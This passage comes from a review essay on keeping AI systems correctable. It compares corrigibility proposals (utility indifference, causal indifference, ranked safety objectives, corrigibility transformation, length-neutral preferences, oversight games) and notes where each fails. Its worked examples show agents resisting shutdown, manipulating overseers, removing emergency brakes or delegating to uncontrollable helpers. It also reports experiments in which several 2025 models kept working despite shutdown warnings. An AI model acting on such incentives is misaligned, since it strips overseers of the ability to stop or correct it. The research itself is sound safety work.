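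One could reply that the training objective matters even if it doesn't fully determine the result. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF rewarded convincing errors, and the models produced more of them. An objective that doesn't reward fooling people should at least not teach a model to do it. This is a good reason to prefer better training objectives, but it doesn't answer Shah's point about unfamiliar situations, where people would most need the assistant to defer.

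A stronger reply is to keep the reasoning about preferences outside the trained network, in a procedure that people wrote. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, though it isn't presented as an answer to Shah. When a user makes an ambiguous request, the system has a language model list several things she might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates her answers to possible questions, estimates how much better it could do with each answer, and subtracts the burden of asking. It asks a question only if the result is better than acting at once. The rule for deferring is in the code, and anyone can read the list of possible meanings.

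One test of the system used a household cooking task in which each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, the system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, the system also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, as the theory predicts. None of the other methods tested on that task adapted in this way.

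Ordinary reasoning models behaved differently. More reasoning effort generally led to fewer clarifying questions and only small, uneven improvements in their answers. They seem to have used the extra effort to compose an answer without considering whether they had understood the question. This supports Shah's suspicion that general training doesn't produce the kind of assistant the theory describes.

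The explicit procedure only partly escapes his objection, because a trained model still lists the possible meanings, scores them, imitates the user and estimates how satisfied she would be. If the right meaning isn't on the list, the system has a misspecified model and may do the wrong thing with high confidence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the procedure reasonably robust to errors in its model of the user, but they haven't tested it with real people, and it looks only one question ahead. The procedure does make failures easier to diagnose, because an engineer can check whether the correct meaning was on the list and how much weight it got. That is much harder to do with a network that only outputs its next action.

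## What can be added to the objective to protect human control?

An AI that defers because it is unsure what people want may stop deferring once it becomes confident, even if it is wrong. Several researchers have therefore tried to protect human control by adding something to the objective, so that the protection still works if the AI is wrong about what people want. The addition has to address the AI's incentives to resist shutdown, to cause it, and to manipulate the person who decides whether to shut it down. No proposal so far removes all three incentives without strong assumptions, and most proposals make the AI less useful.

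### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-authors set out the usual requirements in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. As Carey and Everitt quote them, a corrigible AI must at least:

- put up with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault;
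- keep itself open to correction and shutdown even as it modifies itself or builds other AIs, which must be corrigible too.

The 2015 paper also gave a more formal list, which adds that the AI must not try to cause its own shutdown and must otherwise pursue its normal goal. The first requirement is needed because designers might simply reward shutdown. If the delivery robot scored 1 for delivering a parcel and 2 for being switched off, its best plan would be to alarm passers-by until somebody pressed the switch. The second requirement excludes machines that are easy to switch off because they never do anything.

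### Compensating the AI for shutdown

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, pays the AI exactly what a shutdown takes away. Write N for its score on the normal task and S for its score after a shutdown order. If somebody presses the button, the AI receives S plus a compensation of

f = E[N | nobody presses] − E[S | somebody presses].

The AI's expected score is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button. A large penalty in S for continuing after the order makes the AI obey it.

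The delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and has a one-in-ten chance of being switched off on the way. If it is compensated with 1 for being switched off, its expected reward for leaving the switch alone is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Disabling the switch would also bring 1, minus the effort, so the robot has no incentive to do it. The compensation has to be exact. With a compensation of 0.5, the robot would gain 0.05 by disabling the switch, and with a compensation of 2, it would have an incentive to get itself switched off.

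Compensation makes Carey's faulty assistant, the one with the sign error, indifferent between the route that passes the shutdown button and the one that avoids it. Carey points out that a reward of just 0.01 for avoiding the button is then enough to make the assistant avoid it, which brings back the loss of 50. Such a reward can arise unintentionally if the route without the button is slightly shorter.

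The AI also chooses its early actions as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the robot has emergency brakes that it needs only when somebody orders it to stop, and that removing them raises the value of its delivery from 0.95 to 1. A compensated robot removes them. For the same reason, it might hand the parcel to a faster robot that has no off switch. In both cases people lose the ability to stop the delivery, even though the robot isn't trying to escape shutdown.

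### Ignoring value gained through the human

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the AI prepare for both possibilities. It maximises

E[N | do(nobody presses)] + E[S | do(somebody presses)],

where "do" means that an outside intervention settles whether somebody presses, regardless of what the AI has done. The AI can't gain by changing the chance of an order, because the formula gives each case a fixed weight. Suppose failing to stop when ordered scores −10.

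| Robot's plan | Nobody presses | Somebody presses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the brakes | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Remove the brakes | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Under utility indifference, the AI chooses between these plans using only the "nobody presses" column, whereas under causal indifference it adds the two columns and keeps the brakes. Causal indifference also gives the AI a reason not to build helpers that wouldn't stop. It would even keep Carey's assistant off the route without the button, as long as being out of reach counts as failing to stop.

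Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt described a more general version in 2022, called a *path-specific objective*. An AI's action can affect its reward along several causal paths. Designers choose which paths shouldn't count, such as those that run through the human's decision, and the AI optimises as if its actions had no effect along them. A video recommender could then be rewarded for finding a viewer better videos, but not for making her easier to please.

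An AI that gains nothing by influencing the human may also have no reason to avoid influencing her. Carey and Everitt construct a case where both kinds of indifference fail for this reason. The human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and if the AI leaves her alone, she asks for what she wants. Manipulating her happens to help the AI with its task, but it can also keep her from requesting a shutdown she would have wanted. Under either kind of indifference, the AI manipulates her and then does as she says. When she wrongly leaves it running, she loses 4. Her average result is −1/4, so she would do better to have it switched off from the start.

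Neither method makes the AI keep her informed, for much the same reason. Suppose the AI notices a flaw in its plan that would make her press the button if she knew about it. The objective excludes anything the AI could gain or lose through her decision, so it gains nothing by warning her and won't do so if writing the warning takes any effort.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An obedient AI is therefore safe only if the human gives the right order. Carey and Everitt include this in their definition of *shutdown instructability*. Write H = 0 for a request to shut down, S = 0 for a completed shutdown (S no longer stands for a score), and U for the human's utility. Three conditions must hold:

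- obedience: the AI shuts down, along with any AIs it has created, whenever she asks, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1;
- vigilance: the AI ensures that she asks for a shutdown whenever she would be better off with one, given what she can observe;
- caution: shutting the AI down would do no harm on average, so E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting these conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Whatever she observes, if letting the AI continue would be worse than a shutdown, she asks for a shutdown (vigilance) and the AI shuts down (obedience). Otherwise, the result is at least as good as a shutdown. Her expected utility is therefore never lower than a shutdown would give her, and caution ensures that a shutdown gives her at least 0 on average.

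Without caution, an AI could make itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a power grid, so that leaving it running is worth −30 to the human and switching it off is worth −100. A vigilant human would leave it running and an obedient AI would accept her decision, but she would be much worse off than if nobody had built it.

The proof makes no assumption about what the AI believes or wants, so it holds even if the AI's model of human preferences is wrong, as long as the three conditions are met. It also covers a human who changes her mind. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if, for every change in her values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant, she does at least as well as she would with a shutdown. The chatbot that manipulated its user and did the opposite of what she asked fails this test.

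Some manipulation is still possible. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. The human is better off with the AI running, so she has no reason to stop it if she is vigilant. The AI may also change her mood, her preferences and her orders about anything except shutdown. It may even manipulate her into being vigilant, if it does enough good to make up for this.

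This approach requires constant supervision, and its conditions are hard to build in. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a task reward subject to all three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the AI to maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or penalising irreversible effects. But the theorem holds only if the human is certain to be vigilant, and they expect existing methods to fall short of that in some cases.

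### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi uses objectives that designers can write down without knowing what people want. An assistant has five of them, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order:

1. deference, which scores +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting or switching itself off;
2. switch access, which penalises any change in the chance that the off switch works;
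3. truthfulness, which scores +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise;
4. low impact, which penalises changes to a range of other measures, compared with doing nothing;
5. the ordinary task, whose payoff is never larger than B in either direction.

The weights have to be far enough apart. An assistant that waits gains 2α₁ on deference and can lose at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on truthfulness, impact and the task, so 2α₁ must be larger than that sum. Similar conditions put truthfulness above impact and the task, and impact above the task. If B is 1 and any impact that the design must prevent scores −0.5 or worse, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. Waiting then gains 20 and can lose at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19.

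Nayebi proves that if the weights meet these conditions, every optimal assistant in a one-round, partially observable off-switch game waits whenever it can. Such an assistant also leaves the switch working, says only true things, keeps its impact to a minimum, and pursues the task within those limits. This holds regardless of what each side can see, and even if the human makes mistakes. In the file-deletion game, the ordinary assistant did best by running legacy code without asking. Nayebi's assistant would ask, and because this version of the game includes messages, it could also tell the human which code it has.

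However, the truthfulness objective doesn't require the assistant to tell her anything. The assistant can satisfy it by staying silent, or by telling her only the truths that make a bad plan look good. An assistant whose task objective matches her interests would want to inform her, but one with the wrong task objective could use these selected truths to get her permission. The design also makes the assistant ask about everything, because waiting scores the same for trivial proposals as for high-stakes ones.

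Nayebi also proves a version for imperfect assistants. Suppose the learned objective is never off by more than ε₁, and the assistant's plan falls short of the best one by at most ε₂. The chance that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has a forbidden impact is then at most C(ε₂ + 4ε₁), where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is 3.2, so if ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01, the limit is 16 per cent. Wider gaps would reduce C, but they would also magnify errors in the safety objectives, which have the larger weights. The theorem also assumes that the learned objective's error stays within ε₁ in every situation, which testing a sample of situations can't establish. A further theorem extends the approach to many rounds and to assistants that create other AIs.

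An assistant can satisfy all of this and still do harm, because the human may approve harmful actions. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. To show that the design does benefit the human, Nayebi borrows Carey and Everitt's proof but assumes that she is already vigilant, whereas they require the AI to keep her vigilant.

The ranking works as a weighted sum only because B limits what the task can be worth. Without a limit, a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite penalty for disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues instead give a shutdown order *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the order. They also show that the AI's preference between staying on and being off has to depend on what the human orders. A fixed preference for staying on would lead it to resist shutdown, and a fixed preference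 for being off would lead it to seek shutdown. They admit that a preference that depends on the order is hard to learn from data. Taken literally, lexical priority would also have the AI abandon its whole task if that made a shutdown order even one in a billion less likely to fail.

### Removing the stake in being corrected

Changing an AI's goal threatens that goal in the same way as a shutdown does. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, treats the two together as "updates" and shows how to turn almost any goal into one that accepts them. The method first gives the AI a free way to reject updates, so that it never has reason to spend anything on blocking them. It then scores each action by how well that action would serve the original goal if the AI rejected every update, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting them. In symbols,

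R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with updates rejected) + δ if the AI accepts updates,

where Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal. The AI maximises only the immediate R_C. It still plans ahead, because the prediction covers the future, but it has no future score to protect.

Suppose disabling its switch takes 0.02 off the delivery robot's score, and δ is 0.01.

| Robot's plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
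|---|---|---|
| Deliver, ignore stop orders | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver, obey stop orders | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| Disable the switch, ignore any orders | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Disable the switch, obey any orders | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The original goal favours ignoring orders, or disabling the switch if ignoring them were impossible. The transformed goal favours delivering the parcel and obeying.

Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the AI's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were certain to survive, provided that the original goal does not treat its own survival as an end in itself. If the world also responds only to the AI's actions and not to which goal it has, the AI loses no performance before the first update signal. Neither condition requires the goal to be a good one, so the method could protect people from an AI with the wrong values.

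The method does not make the AI protect the off switch. Hudson notes that the AI has no reason to avoid blocking an update if blocking it has no downside for the AI, so engineers have to give interference a downside. Carey's 0.01 causes the same problem as before, because a route that is slightly better for the original goal and happens to miss the button still scores higher. The AI also won't keep people informed unless the original goal already leads it to. Engineers also have to build in a working way to refuse shutdown, which an AI that learned the wrong thing in training could use.

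Hudson's method avoids one fault of utility indifference, which is that an AI compensated according to its own expectations could gain by convincing itself that it was about to receive a large reward. Hudson's method gives the reward after the AI chooses an action but before it carries out that action, so any change the action makes to the AI's beliefs comes too late to increase the reward. Hudson also extends the method to AIs that the first one creates, though this requires engineers to recognise every action that creates one.

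In one experiment on a small grid, an agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal on its way to a goal but leave the authorised one working. The transformed agent usually did so, but the four alternatives almost never did. In the other experiment, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. An agent with a large reward for being updated did well but often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went to get corrected. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour.

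### Having no preference about how long to run

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so. The conditions include having consistent preferences, planning ahead, and not caring for its own sake whether they have tampered with the shutdown button. Such an agent tries to keep the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, depending on which outcome it prefers. A useful agent will usually prefer one or the other.

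*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. For example, a delivery robot trained this way would prefer delivering ten parcels in a full shift to delivering nine. It would have no preference between delivering two parcels before an early shutdown and ten in a full shift. Raising the ten to eleven would not change this, whereas a robot that was indifferent between the two options would then prefer the full shift.

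Thornley proves that this property, together with other conditions, makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the robot has a 10 per cent chance of being stopped early, and delivers two parcels if it is stopped and ten if it isn't. Tampering with the switch would cut that chance to 1 per cent but take enough time to reduce deliveries by 0.1 parcels in either case. For an ordinary robot, the expected number of deliveries is 9.2 if it leaves the switch alone and 9.82 if it tampers, so it tampers. For a robot that always gives the two lengths equal weight, the average is 6 if it leaves the switch alone and 5.9 if it tampers, so it leaves the switch alone.

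The robot has no reason to give up reward to run longer, but it would accept a longer run if it lost nothing by it. It would still prefer a route that avoids the button and scores 0.01 higher at every length, so this design doesn't solve Carey's problem either. Hudson adds that ignoring the odds can give very unlikely events too much influence. Suppose early shutdown has a one-in-a-million chance, and a different plan would deliver four parcels in that case but only nine in a full shift. Weighting both cases equally, the robot values this plan at 6.5 and the normal one at 6, so it almost certainly delivers nine parcels when it could have delivered ten.

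Thorstad objects that running for longer is often the right thing to do. He describes a grid on which an agent has two steps to collect coins but can get three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. Thornley and other researchers trained agents to be neutral about how long they run. These agents would choose between the short and long games at random, so if the short game yields one coin, they would average 1.5. If the long game yielded 100 coins, they would average 50.5, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The researchers accept that their measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with others that run for equally long, isn't usefulness in the everyday sense.

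Thorstad also thinks Thornley's framing of the problem leaves out the effect of asking an agent to stop. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. A request is evidence of harm, and it also gives an agent that respects people's wishes a further reason to stop, because such an agent cares whether it defies a request. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an AI never cause its own shutdown, because perhaps an AI should shut itself down if it is about to cause a catastrophe.

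He finds the experimental evidence for resistance weak too. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, all released in 2025, kept working 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 2 per cent or less for two of them but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4, which had to be told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

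Thorstad is right that an agent may behave differently after a request, but this doesn't address what it does beforehand. If an AI would rather carry out its plan but will give it up once somebody objects, it has an incentive to keep people from finding out about the plan. Thorstad's enriched version of the model begins with the human's decision whether to make a request, so it doesn't cover this case.

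### Letting the AI choose when to ask

Ranking deference first makes an assistant ask too often. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, instead let the AI and the human learn when questions are worthwhile. They add a control layer to a finished AI without retraining it. At each step the AI proposes an action and the layer chooses to *play* or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. If the layer asks and the human oversees, the human can approve the action, replace it or shut the AI down. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

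Their first theorem concerns Markov potential games, in which a single function Φ changes by the amount either player gains from changing their own behaviour. The AI's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's policy, and the human's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. Suppose the human's policy stays the same and the AI gains 3 by acting in a situation where it used to ask. Then Φ must have risen by 3, so the human also gains at least 3, provided that the other term in her value doesn't fall when the AI asks less. Under these conditions, giving the AI more independence can't harm the human if it benefits the AI.

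The proviso excludes people who value being asked for its own sake, such as someone who wants to approve every deletion herself. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players identical rewards, but then the theorem shows only that what is good for one player is good for the other. If the AI has a private reward that differs from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a difference of 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4.

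Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that designers can specify, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, because neither the AI nor the human can reduce the burden alone without risking safety. They also prove that if each safe correction loses at most ε compared with the AI's usual plan, the total loss on the original task is at most ε/(1 − γ). This limit may be weak, since with ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99 it is 10, the AI's entire reward for reaching the goal in their first experiment.

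In that experiment, an AI had learned to cross a grid before the researchers put lava on its route. The human could recognise lava but knew nothing about the goal, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Ignoring later steps, asking and overseeing were therefore worthwhile together if they had more than a 0.4 per cent chance of preventing an unsafe move. Unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to none, and the AI and human ended up asking and overseeing about 28 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried the method on 144 tasks with software tools, where it reduced safety violations, but a second language model played the human.

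The layer reduces the number of questions by relying on the AI to ask them. If the layer chooses to play, the human can't override the action. Overman and Bayati intend this as a model of settings where forced intervention isn't practical. Their method also requires a list of unsafe actions for every situation, and the layer has no incentive to ask about an action missing from that list.

### Should deference depend on the AI's values?

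Russell and Thorstad expect an AI to defer to people because it cares about what they want. Such an AI would take an objection seriously without a special rule requiring it to, and adding the rule reduces performance even if nobody ever needs it. Obedience can also be harmful. Carey and Everitt accept that some users will give unreasonable or dangerous orders and that designers may have to limit those users' control.

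Carey, Hudson and Thornley want protection that works even if the AI has the wrong values. Carey and Everitt argue that a corrigible AI is supposed to help people correct its errors, including errors in its utility function, so a method that already needs the right utility function isn't a solution. Hudson similarly objects that the off-switch game assumes an AI that already tries to maximise a human's utility. Thorstad's point that even a flawed AI would probably heed an urgent plea doesn't cover cases like Carey's sign error.

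A separate protection can contain errors too. If somebody reversed the sign of Nayebi's deference objective, the assistant would score 1 for acting and −1 for waiting. Because that objective has the largest weight, the assistant would never ask again. Designers also have to define shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that doing so would achieve little if the AI had already passed its work to others.

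A separate protection is much shorter than a description of what people want, so engineers have a better chance of finding a mistake in it. They can give an AI thousands of stop orders before release and count how many it obeys. But Shah's objection also applies here, since an AI may obey every order in testing for a reason that no longer holds after release. Hudson answers that training on the transformed goal rewards accepting updates at every step, so an AI should learn to accept them early and keep doing so as its other goals change. The only evidence for this so far comes from two small gridworlds.
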